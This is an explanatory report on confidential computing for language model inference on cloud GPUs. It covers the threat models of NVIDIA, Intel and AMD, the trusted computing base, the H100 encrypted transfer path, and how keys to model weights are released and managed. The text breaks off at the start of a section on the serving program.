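# Confidential computing for language model inference on cloud accelerators: the threat model and the trusted computing base

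## The parties, the hardware and the path of a request

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for running a program on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner read or alter the program's data. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt its data to compute on it, and anyone who administers the machine can then read that data in memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of chip makers, cloud companies and software firms, defines confidential computing in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as the protection of data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based ...".

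Large language models are an awkward case for confidential computing, which was first developed for ordinary processors. Most of a language model's computing happens on an accelerator, a GPU or similar chip for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The machine also holds two sets of secrets that belong to different people.

### Who wants what kept secret

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties. The model owner trained the model, or adapted it with its own data, and wants to keep the weights and architecture secret because anyone who copies both has the model. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and the architecture is the layout of the operations that use them. The data owner, usually the end user, wants to keep prompts and outputs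 secret. The operator is the cloud provider or data centre that owns the physical machine. It wants to be unable to read the other parties' secrets, and to be able to show them that it is unable.

These are roles, and one company can fill two of them. When a model owner installs a model in a customer's own data centre, the customer is both data owner and operator, and only the weights need hiding. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted inference service that the company sells, lists Cohere itself among the parties that must not see a plaintext prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat data secrecy and model secrecy as independent goals, so a system can provide either without the other.

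The KV cache needs the same protection as the prompt. It stores intermediate results for every token (a word or a piece of one) that the model reads, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token of the answer. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open-source prototype of a confidential inference service, cites work showing that an attacker can reconstruct the prompt from this cache.

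Both owners also need the computation to be the one they agreed to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical question that travels over a perfectly private channel, without being intercepted, but is disclosed because the program that receives it forwards it to an insurance company.

### Why the chip needs plaintext

A forward pass through a neural network multiplies inputs by weights, layer after layer, and ordinary arithmetic units need the actual values of both. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the server add and multiply ciphertexts without a decryption key, so only the client can read the result, but it is slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with the small model Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. Without encryption, the same step takes about 0.03 seconds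 on an H100, according to *Cerium* (2025), so the encrypted version is about 3,000 times slower. For generating the answer, *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

Speed aside, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) may not protect the model owner. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server holds the weights in plaintext.

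### The closed room and its proof

Plaintext has to exist somewhere on the operator's machine, and confidential computing tries to isolate it there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated environment that can prove what code it is running and whose contents other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The code itself need not be secret. For inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program that loads the model to be open to audit by the parties who depend on it. The weights and prompts arrive later, as data.

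On cloud servers the TEE is usually a confidential VM. A virtual machine (VM) is a computer defined in software, and the hypervisor, the program that runs many VMs on one physical machine, can normally read the memory of each. Two processor features, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, prevent this for confidential VMs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential VM gets its own temporary key, which an engine in the processor's memory controller uses to encrypt data written to the VM's private memory and decrypt data read from it. The host, which is the operator's own software on the machine (boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor), still starts the confidential VM and can stop it at any time.

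Firmware is code that runs on the small controllers inside a chip or board, below the operating system. An H100 contains several such controllers, which help set up and run its confidential mode.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or malicious behavior would break the security guarantee. "Trusted" here means that the user's security depends on a component, whether or not it is trustworthy. Cohere's list for its service includes the processor and the GPU with their firmware, Intel's attestation service, the pipeline that builds the VM image, the containers inside the VM, and the user's own device. The list excludes Cohere, the cloud provider and the network.

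A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the original changes. Attestation is a signed report of measurements. In the sequence the Confidential Computing Consortium describes, the party seeking assurance sends a random challenge, and a trusted hardware component gathers the measurements and signs them together with the challenge. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurements with known-good values. The challenge stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. On the H100, the signing key derives from identities that NVIDIA placed in the silicon, so anyone who relies on the report must also trust NVIDIA.

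### Bringing the accelerator inside

A confidential VM covers the processor and its memory. The GPU is a separate device with its own memory, connected by a link called PCIe. By default, the VM treats the GPU as untrusted, like any other peripheral.

Some accelerators have native support, meaning they contain their own TEE. Such a chip isolates its memory, decrypts incoming data itself, switches off debugging and performance counters, and signs attestation reports. In principle, it could be the only TEE in the system. If the decryption key exists only inside the accelerator, the processor passes along ciphertext, and the processor's software needs no protection.

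NVIDIA's design needs a second TEE on the CPU. Biderman, Narayan and Ré explain the practical reason in *Mind the Trust Gap*, an account of a Stanford prototype. The inference server runs on the CPU, where it handles the plaintext prompt and the weights and launches work on the GPU. Without a TEE there, the operator could read the prompt and weights even if the GPU were confidential. The usual arrangement is therefore a confidential VM, a GPU in confidential mode, and an encrypted channel between them. According to Allen and colleagues, the H100's confidential mode became generally available in June 2024. They also list the H200 and the Blackwell generation as supporting hardware, and name Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud among the companies that sell confidential inference in production.

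An accelerator without these features can still be attached to a TEE on the processor. One method is to have the processor or the hypervisor ensure that only the TEE can reach the device. If the hypervisor does this, it joins the TCB, which is undesirable because it is the operator's software. Alternatively, designers can treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE, but they must then trust everything else that runs in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call attachment "not airtight" because data travels unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator, and the accelerator's memory and debugging features need protection by other means.

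Attachment matters because much of the industry's hardware is not NVIDIA's. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 says in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. The source is weak, but the claim is compatible with *OpenPcc*'s description of Google's Private AI Compute, which combines AMD's confidential VMs with TPUs and a proprietary form of attestation.

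### One prompt, there and back

Suppose someone at a laptop asks an assistant to summarise a medical letter. The assistant runs Llama-3-8B in a confidential VM on an Intel server with one H100, as in the *OpenPcc* prototype.

The laptop first requests an attestation token covering both the processor and the GPU. It checks the token's signature and measurements, and checks that the token is bound to the server's public key. Without that last check, an attacker in the middle could forward a genuine token and substitute their own key. A fresh token takes about two seconds to produce, but the laptop can reuse it until it expires some minutes later. An ordinary service provides only a web certificate, which authenticates the server's name but not the software it runs.

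The letter is in plaintext on the laptop, and malicious software there could read it whichever service is used. The laptop then encrypts the prompt, as it would for an ordinary service with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The two services differ in where they decrypt the prompt.

An ordinary service often decrypts the prompt at the gateway, the front-end machine that distributes requests among servers. The company that runs the service can read and log the prompt there, and so can an intruder. The *OpenPcc* gateway holds no session key. It reads the address of the target server and forwards the rest as ciphertext, so the prototype can run it on an unprotected machine. Some services that use a TEE don't keep the prompt encrypted all the way to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a variant in which the provider decrypts the prompt on arrival and then passes it to the TEE. The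 weights can still be safe in that design, but the provider can read every prompt.

When the request reaches an ordinary server, the letter sits in the virtual machine's memory in plaintext, where an administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy it. On a confidential server, the encrypted request first lands in memory that the VM shares with the host. The VM copies it into private memory, decrypts it there and splits the text into tokens. A host that dumps the private memory gets ciphertext. Software inside the VM can still read the letter, though, and the hardware will not prevent the inference server from writing prompts to a log that leaves the VM. Biderman and colleagues' own demonstration had a form of this problem. It used an Azure machine with closed-source VM code, so they acknowledge that its users still had to trust Azure.

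The tokens then have to get to the GPU. Ordinarily a GPU fetches data straight from main memory, and the tokens cross the PCIe link in the clear, open to the host and to anyone with a probe on the link. A confidential VM's private memory is closed to the GPU as it is to other devices. The two therefore communicate through a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared, unprotected memory. Gu and colleagues traced how this works on the H100:

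1. At start-up, the NVIDIA driver in the VM and a controller on the GPU negotiate a master secret and derive a set of keys from it.
2. To send data, the driver encrypts it in private memory and copies the ciphertext into the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, verifies that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory.
4. Results come back the same way in reverse, under a different key.

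A counter advances with every message, so replaying an old ciphertext fails. The host can read the buffer at any time, but everything in it is encrypted except some headers around the commands. The weights, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, crossed the same link when the service started. If the model owner wants them hidden from the operator, they reach the VM encrypted, and the VM must obtain the key before it can decrypt them.

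Inside the GPU, the weights, tokens, intermediate results and KV cache are all in plaintext. On an ordinary server, the host can read all of it through the address windows that PCIe devices open to the operating system. In confidential mode, the H100 sets aside most of its memory as a compute protected region, and a hardware firewall blocks access to that region through those windows. *OpenPcc* and Biderman and colleagues both write that confidential mode encrypts the data in GPU memory, but Gu and colleagues, who studied the mechanism in much more detail, report that it does not. The H100 relies on access control alone, on the assumption that nobody will cut open the chip package to probe the memory inside.

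The model generates the answer one token at a time. As it does, the KV cache grows, and encrypted commands and results pass through the bounce buffer. An ordinary serving program may keep the cache afterwards to save work if a similar prompt arrives. Without confidential mode, the host can read the cache for as long as it exists. Confidential mode prevents this but does not make the serving program delete the cache. In the *OpenPcc* design, the server wipes the cache, the decrypted prompt and the keys for that request before sending the response.

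Finally, the VM encrypts the summary under the session key and sends it back through the gateway to the laptop. On the ordinary route, everyone who could read the letter can also read the summary. On the confidential route, the operator still learns when the request came, how large it was and which model it called. Cohere lists such traffic patterns among the risks its service does not remove.

The extra encryption adds little overhead because little data crosses the boundary compared with the arithmetic done behind it. Against the same service without protection, *OpenPcc* measured a median increase of 6.7% in the wait for the first token and a median loss of 3.8% in generation speed. The worst delay, 29%, came with the shortest prompts sent one at a time, where the GPU has so little to do that fixed overhead dominates. The overhead is also larger for small models. Biderman and colleagues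 found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 22% with a model of 3 billion parameters and by 0.3% with one of 32 billion.

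## The chip makers' threat model

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a system should withstand, and those it need not. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD have each published one for confidential computing. All three remove the operator's software from the TCB but keep the chip makers in it. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier describes the result as a split between the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

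The case for drawing the line there is that a customer can avoid trusting the operator but not the chip maker. Some chip has to compute on the plaintext, so its maker is in the TCB of any rented machine, confidential or not. The operator's part of the TCB is large. It includes the host's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and drivers, with all their bugs, and every employee who can log in to them. AMD (2020) cites both prying administrators and bugs in the provider's infrastructure as reasons for the technology, so even customers who trust their provider's intentions stand to gain. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI judges in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that confidential computing adds significant defence in depth and can shrink the TCB, although it has known vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications.

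Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a deployment guide, the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, attestation evidence and a key release policy, rather than having to read one another's source code. The policy allows a decryption key to be released only to a workload whose attestation meets set conditions. NVIDIA accepts that some high-assurance customers will still want a source review or an outside audit.

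The chip makers also want existing programs to run unchanged and at close to full speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on the company's Blackwell Ultra GPUs with confidential mode on and off. Throughput was between 1.0% and 7.5% lower with it on, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. Developers had already tuned the serving software for confidential mode. A few features don't work in this mode. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists a function in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, that returns an error because it would give the GPU direct access to the VM's private memory.

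In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a second study from the group that traced the H100's bounce buffers, Gu, Valdez and colleagues found six kinds of data path between the VM and the GPU, with different formats and protections. NVIDIA layered the new protection over old software so that old programs would keep working. The researchers argue that this widens the attack surface and makes the system harder to reason about.

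### From film playback to the H100

NVIDIA's design descends from copy protection for films. Its GPUs can set aside part of their memory as a video protected region, which holds decrypted film frames. A hardware engine that reads from this region faults if it then attempts to write outside it. The exception is a secured display engine, which sends the frames to the screen. The adversary is the computer's owner, who controls the operating system and may try to copy the film. A cloud operator who may try to copy a prompt is in much the same position.

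When confidential computing emerged, a few people at NVIDIA asked whether they could use the same approach for computation. On Ampere, the data-centre generation before the H100's, new firmware partly achieved this. Only a security controller called SEC2 could move data out of the protected memory, and it encrypted the data first. This kept data secret but not code, and it did not stop an attacker from altering either. NVIDIA named it Ampere Protected Memory, to avoid confusion with full confidential computing, and tested it with Microsoft in a private preview on Azure.

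The missing pieces needed new hardware, which the team requested late in the H100's development. The H100 got copy engines that encrypt whatever they write outside protected memory, and a filter on the host-accessible control registers. Early access began in July 2023, and Nertney recommended that developers use it only with representative data and code.

Nertney also traces parallel work on firmware. The V100 authenticated its firmware. The T4 encrypted it so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws, though encryption also hides the firmware from researchers who would report them. Ampere systems added an external microcontroller to check whether the firmware was still valid.

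Confidential mode at first gave each VM a single GPU, whose memory is too small for many large models. NVIDIA later released Protected PCIe, which gives one VM all eight GPUs of a server built on Hopper, the H100's generation. The VM and the GPUs encrypt the data they exchange, but the GPUs send data to one another in plaintext over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. Nertney's 2023 paper had described encrypted NVLink transfers. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left the encryption out for performance reasons. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs.

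Blackwell hardware can also encrypt the PCIe link itself, so that a GPU could access the VM's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents this as a faster alternative on systems with a compatible processor. The first versions of Intel TDX trust no device, but Intel (2024) described an extension, TDX Connect, that lets a confidential VM choose to trust one. Software support has taken longer. Gu and colleagues conclude from the release notes of NVIDIA's driver 590 that Hopper and Blackwell both still relied on bounce buffers. Linux gained initial support for link encryption with version 6.19, in February 2026.

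### What the attacker controls

The GPU's threat model extends the processor's. AMD treats the host's boot firmware, hypervisor, device drivers, other VMs and attached devices as malicious, and assumes that they may work together. The threat model was less strict in AMD's earlier versions, from 2016 and 2017, which assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that had exploitable bugs but was not malicious.

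A malicious hypervisor can harm a VM without knowing the memory key. It can restore an old copy of an encrypted page, overwrite the page with junk, map two of the VM's pages to the same physical memory, or switch the physical page behind an address. AMD's SEV-SNP counters all of these attacks by guaranteeing that a VM reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor enforces this with a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page, and it blocks writes from anyone else. A VM must also approve each new page before using it.

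With a GPU attached, the attacker has more to work with. Gu and colleagues assume someone with physical or remote access who can:

- watch and alter traffic on the PCIe link;
- change the GPU's settings from the host, or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard for remote administration;
- flash the GPU's VBIOS, its start-up firmware, or update its other firmware;
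- reassign a GPU from one confidential VM to another, detach and reattach it, or pull it out of its slot.

NVIDIA's design defends against each of these threats, though the first defense is incomplete. Altered data and commands fail an authentication check, but Gu and colleagues found that some of their metadata is unprotected. A hostile host can therefore still reorder, repeat or drop certain calls to the GPU. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The host must reset a used GPU before a new VM can open an encrypted session with it, and the reset wipes the GPU's memory and destroys the old keys.

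AMD and NVIDIA differ on whether the customer must trust the operator to launch the VM correctly. AMD's presentation on attestation assumes that an untrusted cloud provider may misconfigure the platform or launch the VM incorrectly, and the customer trusts it only for availability. NVIDIA's deployment guide trusts the operator for both availability and "correct launch mechanics". The customer doesn't need this additional trust if they check the attestation report before releasing any secrets, because an incorrect launch should produce a measurement that differs from the expected value. Otherwise, the customer is trusting the operator to have started the right VM.

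### What the vendors exclude

All three companies exclude denial of service from their threat models. Intel's reason is that the hypervisor fully controls the VM's resources, and AMD's is that a malicious hypervisor can always choose not to run the VM. A cloud provider must also be able to take back a machine from a tenant, so AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can regain control at any time. Customers may therefore lose a confidential service without warning, but shutting it down should not expose their data, because the hypervisor cannot access the memory keys, which disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

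The chip makers' threat model excludes probing inside the chip package because it is difficult. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker would have to open the package and reach dense wiring under several protective layers, and would be likely to destroy the chip. The GPU's memory is unencrypted, and the GPU can use it at full speed. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot between them where an attacker could insert a device.

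Side channels are unintended traces of a computation, such as its timing or the pattern of memory pages it touches. NVIDIA closes some of them, for instance by switching off the GPU's performance counters, but its deployment guide excludes side channels as a class without giving a reason. AMD justifies excluding them by arguing that programmers can write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, so that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. It repeated this advice in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, a response to researchers who had shown how a hypervisor could spy on VMs through the processor's cache and bandwidth controls. AMD also argues that "fingerprinting", working out which program a VM is running, matters less because the data is usually more sensitive than the code.

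Neither argument applies well to language models. When an inference server reuses its KV cache for a similar prompt, its timing depends on what people write. A model owner who wants to hide the architecture also has reason to care about fingerprinting.

The chip makers' documents differ on physical attacks, sometimes within one company. Both of NVIDIA's white papers state the goal of preventing interposers on PCIe and DDR memory (the server's main memory) from leaking data or code. An interposer is a small circuit placed between a component and its slot to read or alter the traffic. The papers include "basic" physical attacks in their scope and exclude "sophisticated" ones, but don't define the boundary. NVIDIA's deployment guide excludes all physical attacks. The guide is safer to rely on because NVIDIA cannot meet the goal for DDR memory on its own. Intel or AMD encrypts that memory, so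 their exclusions apply to anyone who rents a confidential GPU.

AMD has been the most consistent chip maker on physical attacks. Its 2020 paper covers cold-boot attacks, in which someone removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but excludes attacks on the memory bus while the VM is running. AMD says such attacks are very complex and need local access and considerable resources. It maintained this position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, where it declined to release any mitigation for an attack that required access to the motherboard.

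Intel's position on physical attacks is less clear. According to an early Intel white paper, TDX offers some defence against an attacker who captures, modifies or relocates memory contents on the memory interface, but not against one who replays old contents. Kodalapura, of Intel's security research group, lists protection against memory probing and memory module swapping among TDX's objectives. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* entry says without qualification that TDX protects VMs from the host "and physical attacks".

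In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer on current DDR5 memory. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke GPU attestation. Intel (2025) replied that the work did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope, though someone who had read only the early white paper could reasonably have expected more protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD again said it planned no mitigation. Schneier calls the attack cheap and simple, which undercuts AMD's original reason for excluding such attacks.

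These exclusions qualify the public claims. On its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises to safeguard data "even from the host infrastructure provider". That is a fair description of the protection against the provider's software and remote administrators, but the provider also has physical access to the hardware.

NVIDIA's guide excludes several failures above the driver, including flawed inference code and an application that logs prompts.

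### The components a customer has to trust

The table below covers the components from the silicon to the GPU driver inside the confidential VM. A server has either the Intel or the AMD parts. The GPU's security depends on a root of trust, which all later checks rely on, and on three controllers that start in sequence: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2. "Reference values" are the known-good measurements that a verifier compares with an attestation report.

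| Component | Maker | Plaintext or keys | How a customer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chip | Intel or AMD | Both | Maker's attestation, with version numbers |
| TDX module and loaders | Intel | Module saves the VM's register contents and assigns memory keys it cannot read | Signature, measurement and version number; published reviews |
| TDX quoting enclave | Intel | Attestation signing key | Version number |
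| AMD Secure Processor and firmware | AMD | Attestation keys | Firmware version in the attestation report |
| GPU chip, including copy engines | NVIDIA | Both | Certificate for a key fused into the chip; NVIDIA's revocation service |
| External root of trust, on some boards | Microchip | Neither, in its published role | No certificate of its own in the GPU's chain |
| VBIOS | NVIDIA | No published account | Signature; NVIDIA's reference values |
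| FSP firmware | NVIDIA | Possibly attestation keys | Signature; NVIDIA's reference values |
| GSP firmware | NVIDIA | Both; negotiates the master secret | Signature; NVIDIA's reference values |
| SEC2 firmware | NVIDIA | Both; has sole access to the fused identity key | Signature; NVIDIA's reference values |
| Kernel and memory drivers | NVIDIA | Both; derive and hand out session keys | Open source code; measurement of the VM image |
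| CUDA driver and runtime | NVIDIA | Both | Closed source; measurement of the VM image |

NVIDIA makes most of the trusted components on the GPU side, and it also signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A customer can verify that a GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA approved, but not what the firmware does. Even specialists have trouble working that out. Speakers at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2023 said the FSP handles attestation, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right, but point out that it makes no difference to security because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary. Their conclusion assumes that the customer already trusts NVIDIA with everything inside that boundary.

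On boards that have Microchip's CEC1736 controller, the controller checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP starts. The FSP's permanent boot code checks the same firmware, so a failure in the controller alone would not let a forged version through.

Intel's code has had more outside scrutiny. Microsoft and Intel jointly reviewed the TDX module and its loaders, and Google reviewed version 1.5 of the module. Neither review covered MCHECK, another piece of Intel code that the security of the module and the loaders depends on. Google did not have MCHECK's source code.

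The drivers belong on the list because they hold the keys at the VM's end. On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 separate keys from their master secret, 32 of them for the copy engines. The VM also has full authority to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the VM therefore bypasses the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU.

### Four attackers

The design defends best against a malicious host administrator. An administrator with full control of the hypervisor who reads the VM's memory gets ciphertext on an AMD machine and a fixed dummy pattern on an Intel one. The GPU's firewall blocks access to its protected memory and most of its control registers. The administrator can switch confidential mode off, but only through a reset that wipes the GPU, and the next attestation would show the change. The administrator can still stop the service. They can also watch which memory pages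 the VM accesses, an attack that AMD's threat model leaves unmitigated.

Another tenant can do less than the administrator. The processor stops one VM from writing to another's pages. Two tenants never use a GPU at the same time, because the current confidential modes assign whole GPUs to a single VM. Nertney's 2023 paper also described plans to share one GPU among several VMs. That would have been riskier, because Gu and colleagues note that published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs typically assume that attacker and victim share direct access to the device. The GPU's memory is wiped before the next tenant gets it. On the processor, tenants may still share caches, and AMD leaves defence against cache side channels to the software.

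An attacker who gets into a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can open a remote desktop, update the boot firmware and cut the power, all over a separate network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects can be "catastrophic" on an ordinary server. In confidential mode, the GPU sends the BMC only anonymous health readings and disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface. Replacing the boot firmware gains the attacker little, since the threat model already treats the host's boot firmware as hostile. Installing an old GPU firmware version with a known flaw and a genuine NVIDIA signature might work better. NVIDIA counts such rollback attacks as in scope, but a valid signature doesn't show that the firmware is current, so the customer's verifier has to check the version too.

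How much a technician at the rack can read depends on the tool. A PCIe analyser records ciphertext and some headers. Memory modules removed and read elsewhere also hold ciphertext. If the technician removes a GPU and restarts it, its memory stays locked until the firmware has wiped it. However, a probe on the NVLink connections of an eight-GPU Hopper server would pick up plaintext, which is a reason to prefer Blackwell for models that need several GPUs. With either GPU generation, Intel and AMD do not undertake to stop an interposer under the server's main memory. The VM keeps its session keys for the GPU in that memory, so a technician who can recover them can decrypt the PCIe traffic without touching the GPU.

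## The wider trusted base: keys, builds and guest software

The chip makers' account of the TCB ends at the driver inside the confidential VM. Designers of whole inference services must also account for who holds the key to the weights, who compiles the program that uses the key, and what that program logs. The June 2025 white paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers these parts in the most detail and lists them alongside the hardware.

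### Each party as the others' attacker

Like the chip makers, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls the host. The attacker may also control the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The model owner, the data owner and the operator should each treat the other two as attackers.

Chip makers draw a single trust boundary, between the VM and the host. During inference, the VM holds secrets belonging to both the model owner and the data owner, and this boundary does not separate them. A data owner who cannot check what the program in the VM does with a prompt has to trust the model owner as well as the hardware.

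Anthropic's own plans were more modest. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, its post accompanying the white paper, describes early research on a loader, a small program that decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. The loader runs in its own VM, and the hypervisor isolates it. Anthropic considered the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator too immature, so it planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. That puts the operator's software back into the TCB. Prompts would also be in plaintext on a second machine, an API server that decrypts each request, processes it and re-encrypts it.

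### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the term "systemic risk" for a flaw in a component that the service relies on. Examples include a hole in the processor's memory isolation, a bug in the GPU's firmware, a broken encryption algorithm, and a backdoor planted at the vendor. The service's developers can rarely repair such a flaw themselves, but they can watch for disclosures and install patches quickly.

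An introduced risk comes from how components are combined, and it would exist even if every component were perfect. Suppose a TEE can run in debug mode, and the model owner's key policy doesn't exclude that mode. Even if the hardware works exactly as documented, an attacker can then start the genuine program with a debugger attached and read the weights as soon as they are decrypted.

The best public evidence on introduced risks comes from WhatsApp's Private Processing, a service Meta built to run language models on users' messages in AMD confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100s. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed it before launch, and its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, including eight high-severity ones. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) attributes the issues to gaps in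 implementation and deployment, not to fundamental flaws in the TEE model. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed with a written justification for each.

Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system, not AMD's or NVIDIA's chips, so we can't conclude from its count that introduced flaws are more common than systemic ones. The review did find that a large company with current hardware made several mistakes, any of which could have undone the protection. Some flaws are both systemic and introduced. Known vulnerabilities in old AMD firmware are a systemic risk, but Meta also erred by letting its client accept a patch level that compromised firmware could falsify.

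### How the key reaches the weights

The model owner encrypts the weights before handing them over, so ordinary cloud storage will do. The usual method is envelope encryption. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key encrypts, or "wraps", the first. The second key stays in a key manager, a service that stores keys and uses them on behalf of callers its policy allows. In the white paper's reference design, key release then works as follows:

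1. The TEE copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped key.
2. It generates a one-time key pair and obtains an attestation report that includes the public half.
3. It opens an encrypted connection to the key manager and sends the report and the wrapped key. The host relays this traffic but can't read it.
4. The key manager verifies the report's signature and compares the measurements with its policy.
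5. If they match, it unwraps the weight key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back.
6. The TEE recovers the weight key with the private half and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The one-time key ties the answer to the machine that supplied the evidence, so a hostile host that submits a copy of someone else's genuine report gets back a ciphertext it can't decrypt.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follows the same pattern but requires more evidence. The report must cover the GPU, the processor and the guest software (everything that runs inside the VM), and include a fresh random number from the verifier. The inference service accepts requests only once the key has arrived. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* suggests using a test key that protects nothing to check, before production, that the key is refused when it should be.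 A VM should not get the key if its disk image is unapproved or if it has a different number of virtual processors from the approved build.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key manager changes the requirement for decrypting the weights from knowing the key to having authorization under the key manager's policy. This makes the key much harder to leak by accident, but it also adds the policy and everyone who can edit it to the TCB.

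### Three places for the key manager

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

| Location | What joins the TCB | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's cloud key service, in the model owner's account | The service, the operator's staff, and every account that can edit the policy | Often has built-in support for attestation policies | The operator is technically able to use the key |
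| A machine the model owner controls | That machine, its administrators, and the owner's own key-management and attestation code | The key is out of the operator's reach | The owner has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key-management code that runs there | The key never leaves protected memory | Keeping the key when the TEE restarts |

The first placement is the most convenient, but it gives the operator back some of the access that the TEE removed. The operator still can't read the VM's memory, but could use the key service to decrypt the copy in storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this placement breaks the assurance given to the model owner.

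They write that the second option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, because someone administers the owner's machine too, and a thief with that person's credentials could presumably change its rules. The option does remove the operator from the key's release, and the cloud account that holds the encrypted weights no longer controls the key as well. In exchange, the owner has to write code that validates attestation reports correctly, and a mistake there could release the key to an impostor.

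The third approach removes both the operator and the outside connection. RAND's report on securing model weights effectively requires it at its top two security levels. It is hard to build because some VM-based TEEs have no persistent storage of their own. One workaround is to keep a TEE running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, but a key stored only there would be lost whenever the operator stopped the VM.

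Other designs change who decides whether to release the key. In NVIDIA's deployment guide, this is a separate key-release authority. The validated example in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses products from the security company Fortanix both to check attestation and to release the key, which makes Fortanix's software part of the TCB. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a design with no third-party key broker. The model owner holds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a base model. The owner and the client each attest the same confidential VM, then the owner sends the key directly to it and the client sends the prompt. This design runs entirely on the processor, without a GPU.

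Anthropic is exploring key servers run by outside parties who validate the trusted code themselves. Anthropic would then no longer decide alone which code may access the data.

### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use Amazon's cloud, AWS, to illustrate the risk of the first placement. A model owner keeps the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and the wrapping key in AWS's key service. The key's policy correctly allows only a TEE with the approved measurement to decrypt.

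An attacker then takes over the model owner's AWS administrator account, perhaps by tricking an employee. The attacker finds the bucket and looks up which key protects its contents. One edit to the policy gives the attacker permission to use the key service to decrypt the weights, which the attacker can then read on any computer.

The attacker's new rule did not require an attestation report, so the attack worked without a forged report or a chip failure. A reviewer who had read only the original decryption policy would have found nothing wrong with it, because the weakness was the separate permission to change that policy. Anyone with that permission can change the policy and then decrypt the weights.

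The white paper recommends restricting who can edit the policy and logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, the owner can also keep the key manager offline except when a server has to load the weights. This does more to prevent theft than logging, which helps trace a theft but can't recover the weights. Approvals for retired builds also have to be revoked, or an attacker could obtain the key with an old but validly signed program that has a known vulnerability.

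The encrypted file also needs some protection, because a thief who has only the ciphertext can store it and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

### Who gets to read the serving program

Once the key has been released, the safety of both owners' secrets depends on the program that receives it. The program handles those secrets in plaintext, and the TEE shields it from view even if it misuses them.

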